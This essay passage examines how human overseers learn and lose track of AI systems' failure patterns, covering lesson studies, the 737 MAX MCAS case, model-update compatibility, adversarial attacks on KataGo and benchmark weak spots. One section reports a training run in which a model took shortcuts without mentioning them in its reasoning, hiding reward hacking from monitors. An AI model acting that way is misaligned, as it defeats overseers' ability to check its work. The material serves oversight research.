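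Some evidence suggests that failures also recur in newer systems. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) examines an AI agent that tried 500 tasks and added lessons to its own instructions after failures. It failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures resembled at least one later failure. But the researchers compared descriptions of what had gone wrong, which nobody could write until the agent had failed. Two failures may have the same cause without sharing anything an overseer could notice beforehand.

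### Can software find the patterns?

Stringham and colleagues knew which groups of problems were worth teaching, so they could test whether software would rediscover them. A language model compared each generated description with the known patterns and rated the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings agreed closely with a person's.

The simplest method, which did best overall, was to give GPT-4o a list of the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the subject, while IntegrAI never scored above 3.25. For questions on abstract algebra, the simple method's description mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups. IntegrAI's description referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which is too general to help anyone decide which maths questions to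 worry about.

Descriptions that score 3 often leave out something essential, and Stringham and colleagues warn that they can mislead. This supports the second explanation for the failed lessons. But the scores measure only whether the software found the known patterns and don't penalise it for inventing others. A method that uses only wrong answers is especially likely to invent patterns, because it can't check whether a feature is just as common among right answers. If most questions mention money, most errors will too. A trainer should therefore calculate the coverage and error ratio of each suggested pattern on new data before teaching it.

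Software can catch some error patterns, so overseers don't need to learn them. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes software that takes a small sample of a model's outputs, uses an automatic checker to separate the valid from the invalid, and learns filters from the difference. Where such a checker exists, a filter is probably more reliable than an overseer's memory, so training should concentrate on errors that no program can recognise.

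### Predicting failures after a lesson

To test the third explanation, Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could predict GPT-3.5's failures, without asking them to answer the questions. Twenty people each read 20 questions and said for each one that they would use the AI, wouldn't use it or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions from the earlier experiment and judged the same questions again.

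Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average change was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect, but the results varied widely by subject.

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Questions that fit no description | 0% | 63% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
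| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios, yet the lessons made participants less suspicious of the model on these questions, where suspicion was justified. Participants predicted failure on them 16 times before the lessons and only 3 times afterwards. Stringham and colleagues think participants treated the questions as a kind of sociology, a subject they had just learned the model does well on.

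The drop for machine learning is harder to interpret. Participants became more likely to expect failure, apparently because they applied a warning about calculations, and their scores fell. But according to the card in the earlier experiment, GPT-3.5 got only 43% of machine learning questions right. Expecting failure was therefore reasonable for the subject as a whole, even if it was wrong for the few questions tested. People can't tell from a description of a group of questions which ones the model will get wrong.

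The questions that fit no description may also inflate the measured benefit. The correct response to these was "uncertain", but before the lessons participants couldn't have known that this meant "no lesson applies". They apparently made up 5 of each person's 20 questions. If the overall score included them, the rise in correct answers on them from 0% to 63% would alone have added about 16 points. The total gain averaged 11 points for participants with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 for the rest, so much of it may come from people learning how to use the "uncertain" button.

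The study had no control group, so it can't show how much people would have improved just from seeing the questions a second time. After a pilot with crowdworkers went badly, the researchers used their own network to recruit doctoral students in language technology and their friends. These participants may have tried harder than strangers would, and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They also took the test immediately after the lesson.

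The earlier participants were crowdworkers, who may have learned less than the doctoral students did, so it is too early to conclude that the lessons worked all along and the earlier experiment measured the wrong thing. Researchers would have to measure both prediction and team accuracy in the same people, with an untaught group for comparison, to settle the question.

Explaining a model's errors is a different skill from predicting them. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained a small language model, and the share who attributed its wrong outputs to the training data rose from 13% to 38%. The students understood more accurately why such models fail, but the researchers didn't test whether they could predict which prompt would produce the next error.

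### From a good prediction to a better answer

Even an overseer who predicts failures well may not improve the final answers. The benefit of a lesson depends on four things:

extra right answers = n × a × (q − p)

Here n is the number of outputs in the group, a is the share on which the overseer recognises the pattern and acts, q is the overseer's own accuracy on such cases, and p is the model's.

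If the overseer rewrites the summaries for 80% of the 60 contracts with handwritten changes and gets 70% of those right, the lesson yields 60 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5), or about 10 more correct summaries. Team accuracy rises only from 90% to 91%, even though the overseer has learned a real weakness and usually acts on it. An experiment would need thousands of judgements to detect such a small change.

The same overseer would make the results worse on the long contracts. The model gets 260 of the 300 right, about 87%, so the lesson would lead to about 40 fewer correct summaries (300 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.867) ≈ −40).

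The error ratio shows how good the overseer has to be. Replacing the model's answers pays off only if

q > 1 ÷ (1 + error ratio)

For a group that just meets the threshold of 0.5, this comes to 67%. People in the exam experiment got only 53% right on their own. If they had followed the advice to avoid the model on such a group, they would have lowered their scores, even though the warning was true. People who knew that the model was weak in a subject and used it anyway may have been making a sensible choice.

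Stringham and colleagues call it an open challenge to guide someone who knows not to use the model but can't do the task without it. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) adds that people may not realise they have reached this point, although common remedies for overreliance assume they can tell when a task exceeds their competence. A lesson could help by pairing each failure pattern with a response, such as using a calculator, looking up the source or passing the case to a specialist. If a lawyer who gets 95% right takes over the contracts with handwritten changes, the same lesson yields about 22 extra correct summaries instead of 10.

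Some people also suspect an error and let it through. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 77 people used a language model to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Researchers had inserted plausible misinformation into the model's answers. Participants who relied too much on the model tended to skim the task and copy whole paragraphs. They also accepted misinformation despite hesitating over it. Accepting suspected errors lowers a in the formula, and better knowledge of the model's weak spots might not raise it.

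### Failures that a fixed test set misses

All these measurements use questions written in advance, so they can't reveal failures that users provoke. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, users got better advice from a chatbot after a lesson in AI literacy and prompting because it copied their own wrong rankings less directly, but their mistakes still appeared in its answers. The lesson had changed what users typed, which changed where the chatbot failed. To measure this kind of weakness, a trainer would need records of real conversations.

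Overseers can't replace measurements of a model's weak spots with their own guesses about which tasks are difficult. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple statistical tools can estimate a model's chance of solving a maths or coding problem from its internal activity, before it writes anything. The difficulty they detect is specific to each model and differs systematically from human judgements. It also varies with the settings used to generate answers, so a list of weak spots may become inaccurate when those settings change, even if the model stays the same.

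## When the system changes after the overseer is trained

A new version of a model can make an overseer's whole list of known weak spots outdated at once. Overseers who still rely on that list may trust the new version where it fails. The fullest public record of such a mismatch comes from aviation. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner contained software that earlier 737s lacked, and most of its pilots did not know the software existed. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the pilots had an overseer's job because they had to notice when it was wrong and stop it.

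### What Boeing added to the 737

This account comes mainly from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They relied largely on the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators for the facts of the crashes.

In 2011, Boeing needed a more fuel-efficient aircraft to compete with Airbus, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column's resistance also slackened in a way the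 rules did not allow.

Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

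### Two hours at a computer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has five levels of training for pilots who move between related aircraft. Level A can consist of reading a bulletin, with no check on whether the pilot has absorbed it. Level B adds a lecture or computer course and a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

Boeing's design objectives included that pilots of the previous generation, the 737 NG, would need no more than Level B training. It had agreed by contract to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two types interchangeably. The committee's staff estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract, a figure that must include aircraft Southwest only had an option to buy. The FAA eventually approved a computer course that took about two hours.

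The training goal affected how Boeing described MCAS. According to notes of a 2013 meeting, employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who set the training requirements did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

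Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and airlines. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, defended the manual by arguing that pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft, not the details of every system. A usable course does have to leave out most of a system, but a function that can push the nose down because of one bad sensor should be among the last things it omits.

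Boeing also had evidence that pilots might struggle. It had assumed that a pilot could respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds, according to CBS News. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the FAA or the airlines.

### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly installed sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

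The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while multiple warnings went off in the cockpit. The crew never regained control, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. An alert that the two sensors disagreed could have helped, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. Boeing knew about this defect and had not told the airlines.

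Boeing and the FAA issued instructions to pilots on 6 and 7 November without naming MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after a normal takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. Secrecy alone is a weaker explanation for this crash, since airlines had known about MCAS for four months. Ethiopian Airlines owned a 737 MAX simulator, but the captain had reportedly not trained on it.

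### Which part was training and which was design

The safe landing in Jakarta shows that a crew with the right knowledge could save the aircraft. It also lends some support to Boeing's first defence, reported by FlightGlobal, that pilots could disable MCAS with the established procedure for a runaway stabiliser (one that moves when it shouldn't). But that crew had a third pilot who was free to watch and think, and three flights are too few to tell how often two trained pilots would have managed alone.

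The reliance on a single sensor, the repeated activation and the missing alert were design failures. Correcting them protects every crew, including those who would not recognise the problem in time. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI, argues more generally that the way to reduce operator error is to change the environment that produces it. Accidents often happen when an operator's mental model does not match the system, but that environment shapes the operator's errors.

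On this evidence, the design created the danger, and the lack of training greatly reduced the crews' chance of escaping it. The two failures were also connected. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the goal of avoiding simulator training discouraged Boeing from adding safety features, such as a synthetic airspeed indicator, that might have required more training.

Regulators eventually dealt with both. According to *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on a US Senate committee's website, the FAA listed six design issues, three of which concerned MCAS alone, and one maintenance issue to correct before the aircraft could return to service. Agreement on training took longer. In April 2019, a month after the second crash, an FAA board still saw no need for extra simulator sessions, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Board Sees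 No Need for New Boeing 737 Max Simulator Training* (2019). Boeing recommended them in January 2020.

The final requirements are in the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020). In a simulator, each pilot had to

- recover from a stall or near-stall in which MCAS activated,
- deal with a runaway stabiliser by turning the trim wheel by hand, and
- use the wheel during an approach, an abandoned landing and a return to level flight.

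One pilot in each crew also had to fly a takeoff with a falsely high angle-of-attack reading, the fault that began both fatal accidents. Other exercises covered a single malfunction that sets off several alerts at once. Pilots must repeat the runaway-stabiliser and false-reading exercises at least every 36 months.

Under the FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), airlines could use a simulator for these exercises only if it ran the new flight software and its trim wheel took a realistic amount of force to turn. A coding team that practises on last year's agent has the same problem as an airline whose simulator runs the old software.

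This training closely resembles the staged failures in the Berlin experiments. But the FAA introduced it together with the design changes, so the aircraft's later safety record can't show how much the training contributed.

### How a better model can make a team worse

Boeing's managers also defended the training goal on safety grounds. They argued that a pilot might fly an NG and a MAX on the same day and should not have to keep remembering which one it was. Software engineers similarly aim for backward compatibility, which means an update keeps working with whatever people built around the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to the overseer's mental model of the AI.

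In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. It is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor, unaware of this, keeps trusting the predictions for those patients.

The compatibility score measures how much of the old model's reliability survives an update:

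C = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have kidney disease, and the old model is wrong about those 50 and no others. The doctor has learned to judge these 50 without the model and gets 45 right. The new model is wrong about only 20 patients. The table compares two versions of the new model, assuming that the doctor's habits stay the same.

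| | Model alone | Compatibility score | Doctor and model together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 950 right | | 995 right |
| New model, 20 errors on elderly patients without kidney disease | 980 right | 930 ÷ 950 = 0.98 | 975 right |
| New model, 20 errors on kidney patients | 980 right | 950 ÷ 950 = 1.00 | 995 right |

In the middle row, the model gets 30 more patients right than before, but the team gets 20 fewer right. The doctor accepts all 20 of the model's new errors and still overrides it on kidney patients, even though the model is now always right about them. As a result, the team does slightly worse than the new model would alone. If a short lesson taught the doctor the new boundary, and the doctor then judged 90% of those elderly patients correctly, the team would get 998 of every 1,000 patients right, 23 more than without the lesson.

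A compatibility score of 0.98 can be falsely reassuring because it counts every case equally, whether or not anyone relied on the model there. The 737 MAX would have scored almost perfectly on ordinary flights. Bansal and colleagues also define a local form of compatibility, which covers only the inputs on which a particular user trusts the model. This form suits oversight better, but a developer with thousands of users can't easily find out where each of them trusts the model.

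### Training a model to avoid new errors

Developers usually train a model to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The loss takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

new loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss. The penalty, D, equals L on cases that the old model got right and zero on all others, and the developer chooses its weight, λ. Suppose the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2. The ordinary loss is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. With λ = 1, the total loss is 3.22 if the old model got this case right and 1.61 if it didn't. Training therefore puts more weight on preserving the correct answers users could already rely on, without rewarding the new model for repeating old mistakes.

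The researchers tested ordinary retraining on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They trained a first model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second was always better overall, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Few commercial updates start from a model trained on 200 examples, so compatibility may usually be higher than this. With the penalty, compatibility rose at first with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy more.

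Another experiment used the game with Marvin, the AI that advises workers about defective objects, to test how updates affect people. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which kept Marvin's errors within the old boundary, so that it failed only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. The compatible update raised workers' scores, while the incompatible one left them with lower scores than they would have had with no update.

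The payoffs made that result likely. A worker who knew the boundary perfectly would earn 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round before the update and 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better Marvin could add at most 15 cents to a worker's earnings, while accepting a single wrong answer cost 16. In a longer game, the workers might have earned more overall with the update. So the experiment shows that an update can hurt a team for a while, but whether it hurts overall depends on how long people use the new version before the next one arrives.

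### How quickly models change

*Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) argues that language models improve so quickly that a fixed mental model of them becomes obsolete. Its own list of weaknesses illustrates this, since it includes scores below 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by two models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview. An overseer who learned from these scores to reject a late-2026 model's advanced mathematics would discard a lot of correct work.

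Change can be just as fast within a year. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment when the benchmark launched, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An overseer who was correctly taught in March that models can't do this kind of task would have been badly wrong by November.

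OpenAI's model achieved that score on a setup adapted to the company's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The software around a model can evidently make a large difference, so an overseer's notes should record the setup as well as the model's name. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to how much a system changes at work, where the tasks are different and an organisation may keep an old version for months.

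Switching between current models can be as disruptive as an update. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they can't give the right answer. The figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
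|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |

The models did not all run at the same effort setting, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 59% is large. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 4% of the other 40 incorrectly and declines the rest, it gives 1.6 wrong answers on average, or about 3% of all its answers. If the second answers 59% of them incorrectly, it gives 23.6 wrong answers, or about 28%. An overseer used to the first model has good reason to assume that any answer it gives is correct. If the overseer assumed the same of the second model, more than a quarter of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

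### A cue that disappeared

An update can also remove the sign that an overseer uses to spot a failure. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can check that reasoning for stated plans to take shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes how this cue changed during one training run. The developers meant to penalise shortcuts, but they accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who relied on the model's own admissions would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the change and more than one in three after it.

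This is worse than an ordinary new weakness because it looks like an improvement. An overseer who logged admitted shortcuts would have seen the count fall by more than half and might have concluded that the model needed less checking. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, so the same change may not occur in other models. But a customer can't see how a vendor trained a model, so they have to test whether a cue still works.

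A test of whether a cue still works has to identify failures without using that cue. Suppose overseers have been taught to look for mentions of shortcuts in an agent's reasoning. A software team could give each new version 50 tasks in which a shortcut is possible and use hidden tests to find out when the agent took one. If the agent takes 20 shortcuts and mentions 18 of them in its reasoning, the cue is still useful, but if it mentions only 8, the team should stop teaching the cue.

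### When retraining pays

Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users is always practical. Updates may come too often, they may change the error boundary in many places at once, and it may be impossible to summarise the changes in terms a person can understand. The first of these objections comes down to arithmetic:

hours gained per release = b × (R − D) − K

R is the number of weeks between releases, and D is the number of weeks from a release until the overseers finish their training. K is the staff time spent finding, teaching and testing the new failure patterns. The remaining term, b, is the staff time that trained overseers save each week by catching more errors, minus any time they waste rejecting good outputs.

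In an invented example, an analyst spends one week running the new model on past cases and reading its errors, and a second week checking the suspected patterns on fresh cases and writing a lesson. Ten overseers take the lesson and a test in the third week, so D is three weeks. K is 100 hours, with 80 for the analyst and two for each overseer. Suppose b is 20 hours a week.

| Weeks between releases | Share of the time that overseers are trained | Hours gained per release |
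|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | −80 |
| 8 | 63% | 0 |
| 13 | 77% | 100 |
| 26 | 88% | 360 |

Retraining breaks even at D + K ÷ b, which is eight weeks here. It would break even at eleven weeks with the same costs and the six weeks that Linja needed for the driving lessons. A stronger model may also have fewer failure patterns worth teaching, which would lower b and delay the break-even point further.

None of these values comes from a real workplace, and b could be far higher where one error can kill someone. In that case, leaving overseers untrained for even three weeks makes little sense. The FAA required airline pilots to finish the new training before they flew the MAX again. Similarly, an organisation that controls when it switches versions can run the old model until the course is over. In the example, it would give up three weeks of the new model's benefits but have trained overseers for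 as long as each version is in use, and retraining would break even at five weeks. It could also skip every second release.

### Release notes, compatibility targets and short courses

The simplest response to an update is a release note, which corresponds to the FAA's Level A. A note that accuracy has risen from 95% to 98% would be true but would not help the doctor. A better note would list the groups of inputs on which the new model does worse than the old one. Vendors have little commercial reason to publish such a list, and they may not know which groups matter to a given customer. Even a good note may have no effect on someone who has trusted the model with elderly patients for a year.

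A compatibility target works without anyone reading or remembering anything. But only the developer can train a model to meet one, and the score counts each output as right or wrong, when a long report or a large change to a program is rarely entirely either. Compatibility also leaves some of the model's improvements unused. In the last row of the hospital table, the doctor keeps overriding the model on 30 kidney patients it now gets right. A target can also tempt a company to play down differences, as Boeing's target did.

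Customers can still measure compatibility themselves. They could run both versions on 1,000 past cases with known answers and read every case that only the old one got right. In the hospital example, this would turn up 20 errors, enough to notice that all the patients were elderly, whereas a sample of 100 would turn up about two.

A short difference course would then teach only what had changed: where the new model fails, which old warnings no longer apply, and which cues have stopped working. It should include practice on the new version, because overseers have to unlearn old habits as well as learn what changed. Bansal and colleagues did not test such a course, and their workers had to discover the change by losing money. Researchers could repeat the experiment, giving some workers a one-sentence description of the new boundary and others a few practice rounds, and measure how much of the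 loss each prevents.

The FAA has a sensible rule for how much training a change requires. According to its *Flight Standardization Board Report*, the most demanding difference between two related aircraft sets the minimum level of training for the pair, however similar they are otherwise. An employer could apply the same rule to AI. If the new version differs only in tone and format, a note to overseers is enough. If it has begun to fail in cases where overseers trust it, they need a course with practice, even if the compatibility score is 0.98. If they would have four seconds to catch a failure that takes ten to recognise, the employer should not rely on training and should keep the old version until the developer fixes the new one.

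## Systems stronger than their overseers: the weakness in Go programs

Most of the overseers described so far could do the job themselves, given enough time. A radiologist can read a scan without the program, and a pilot can fly a 737 with the faulty software switched off. An overseer whose AI system outperforms people can rely much less on their own skill. Go is a good test of whether such an overseer can still know where the system fails, because a program beat one of the world's top players in 2016 and later programs are stronger.

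### A program trained to find a weakness

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. It had learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary began with a random neural network and would have lost nearly every game against KataGo at full strength. It therefore practised first against early, weaker versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. KataGo did not learn from these games. To plan its moves, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers had to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need to examine its internal workings.

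The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo's search was switched off. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained an adversary against the amended version.

The second adversary exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 steps, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search reduced the losses, but KataGo still lost 72% of games with ten million steps per move.

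The adversary was otherwise bad at Go. The novice Tony Wang beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of this work. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The adversary had therefore found one specific weakness in KataGo without becoming a stronger player.

### The ring of stones

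Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which stays on the board as long as it has at least one empty point next to it. The opponent captures the group by filling the last of these points.

Suppose the adversary plays white. It builds a small group inside an area that KataGo's black stones surround, and those black stones join up into a large ring. White then surrounds the ring from outside as well, and the ring begins to run out of empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by responding in time, but it plays elsewhere until White needs only one more move to capture it all.

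Kellin Pelrine, who co-wrote the paper, learned to do the same thing. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI after a computer program finds its weakness* ranks Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play and also used the strategy against other Go programs. Pelrine told the Financial Times, as quoted by Mezha.Media, that the strategy was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

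The fifteen games show that a person can understand and use a specific weakness of a much stronger system. One skilled player, who helped write the paper, played all of them, so they can't show how quickly other people would learn the pattern.

### Repairs to KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to repair the weakness in December 2022. According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, about 0.1% of KataGo's practice games then started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The retrained networks could beat the original adversary, but the adversary won again after the researchers trained it further.

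*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in most games. It also reports that Wu added positions from two newer attacks to the training in February 2024, and that another adversary then beat the May 2024 network.

| KataGo network | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ring repairs | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
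| Before the ring repairs | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

Only the first and third rows use the same amount of search. The attacker's win rate fell by about 31 points between them, so the repairs evidently helped. The later figures are minimums, because an attacker with more training might win more often.

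The researchers also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from the convolutional networks KataGo uses. FAR AI reports that the new program remained vulnerable to the ring attack. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 search steps per move, despite never having played it before.

Pelrine also learned the gift attack, one of the newer attacks, and FAR AI shows a game in which he used it to beat KataGo. So even after the first repairs, people could still use attacks found by a machine, although one game is much weaker evidence than 14 wins in 15.

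The ring attacks that worked in 2023 and 2024 used different shapes inside the ring. Learning to check every large ring with enemy stones inside would have been more useful than memorising the original shape, which was out of date. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes the new shapes as easy for a human to handle correctly. A trainer should describe a failure mode as broadly as the evidence allows, since a repair may remove the known examples and leave the underlying weakness.

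### Three advantages that Pelrine had

The adversary, not Pelrine, found the weakness. It took more than a million games, according to Mezha.Media, and up to 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. A company could run a similar search on a language model if it had an automatic way to tell when the model had failed.

In Go, the rules settle who won each of those million games with almost no effort. If a lawyer had to spend ten minutes judging each of a million contract summaries, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 working years. Code is easier to check because automatic tests can reject a lot of faulty code, but they miss some faults.

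Pelrine could also steer the game towards a ring, whereas an overseer has to wait for the weakness to appear in ordinary work and then notice it. Other people may steer the system towards its weakness, like the imagined customers in the refund pre-mortem who discovered which words always worked.

The overseer's job is easier than Pelrine's in one respect. Pelrine had to play well enough to reach the critical position and finish the game, whereas someone overseeing KataGo would only have to recognise that a ring was in danger and make sure the program responded.

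### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

Language models do far more kinds of work than a Go program, so no single pattern could cover their failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for weak spots that anyone can understand. Their test has 544 questions, grouped into families of four closely related questions. In one question, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

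The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries, they could solve every family. But when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated tries and related questions, the average fell to 85.8%. Some fall is inevitable, because a model that gets each of four questions right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get all four right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89).

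Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. These results are useful but skewed by the choice of questions. A family of questions entered the test only if at least one of five models got its first question wrong at least once in four tries, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions include a picture.

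An overseer can recognise these failures without help, because the researchers chose questions that people can solve without expertise, but predicting them is harder. A model that is wrong on 3% of questions has a ratio of wrong to right answers of 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.03. Even if it were wrong three times as often on pictures, the ratio would be only about 0.1, far below the 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used to decide whether a pattern was worth teaching. A warning that "the model can't count objects in photographs" would be false about nine times in ten. It may still be worth counting the mugs, more because it takes only a few seconds than because the overseer should expect to find an error.

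### Visual errors that people make too

The 73% might suggest that people should check everything visual. Other tests show why that would be a mistake.

*TuringSpace* (2026) examined 380 failed attempts by the three strongest models on interactive spatial puzzles. In 152 of them, the model misjudged depth, size or position in a flat image. For example, when asked to rank glasses by how much water they held, a model put the nearest glass first because it looked largest, a mistake most people would notice.

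But people also judge distances badly. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models about scenes in which something moves. On questions about whether objects lay within a given distance of each other, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions, but at these rates, an overseer who replaced the model's answers to 100 such questions would get about 14 fewer right. People also tended to answer as if nothing had moved. Their accuracy was 84% when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer.

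A true warning, such as "the model misjudges distances", could therefore do harm if the overseer responds by guessing. Measuring the distance with a tape measure would help more than looking again.

Models also have different weak spots, which an overall score hides. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. However, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which sorted 8,573 failures from 24 models, found that the models often failed for the same reason. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models shared one cause. Lessons about why models fail may therefore carry over between models more often than lessons about how frequently they fail.

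### Work that people can still judge

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks each, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning experiments. The models had about the same information as a new employee and one attempt per task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee.

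A newer round in November had a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

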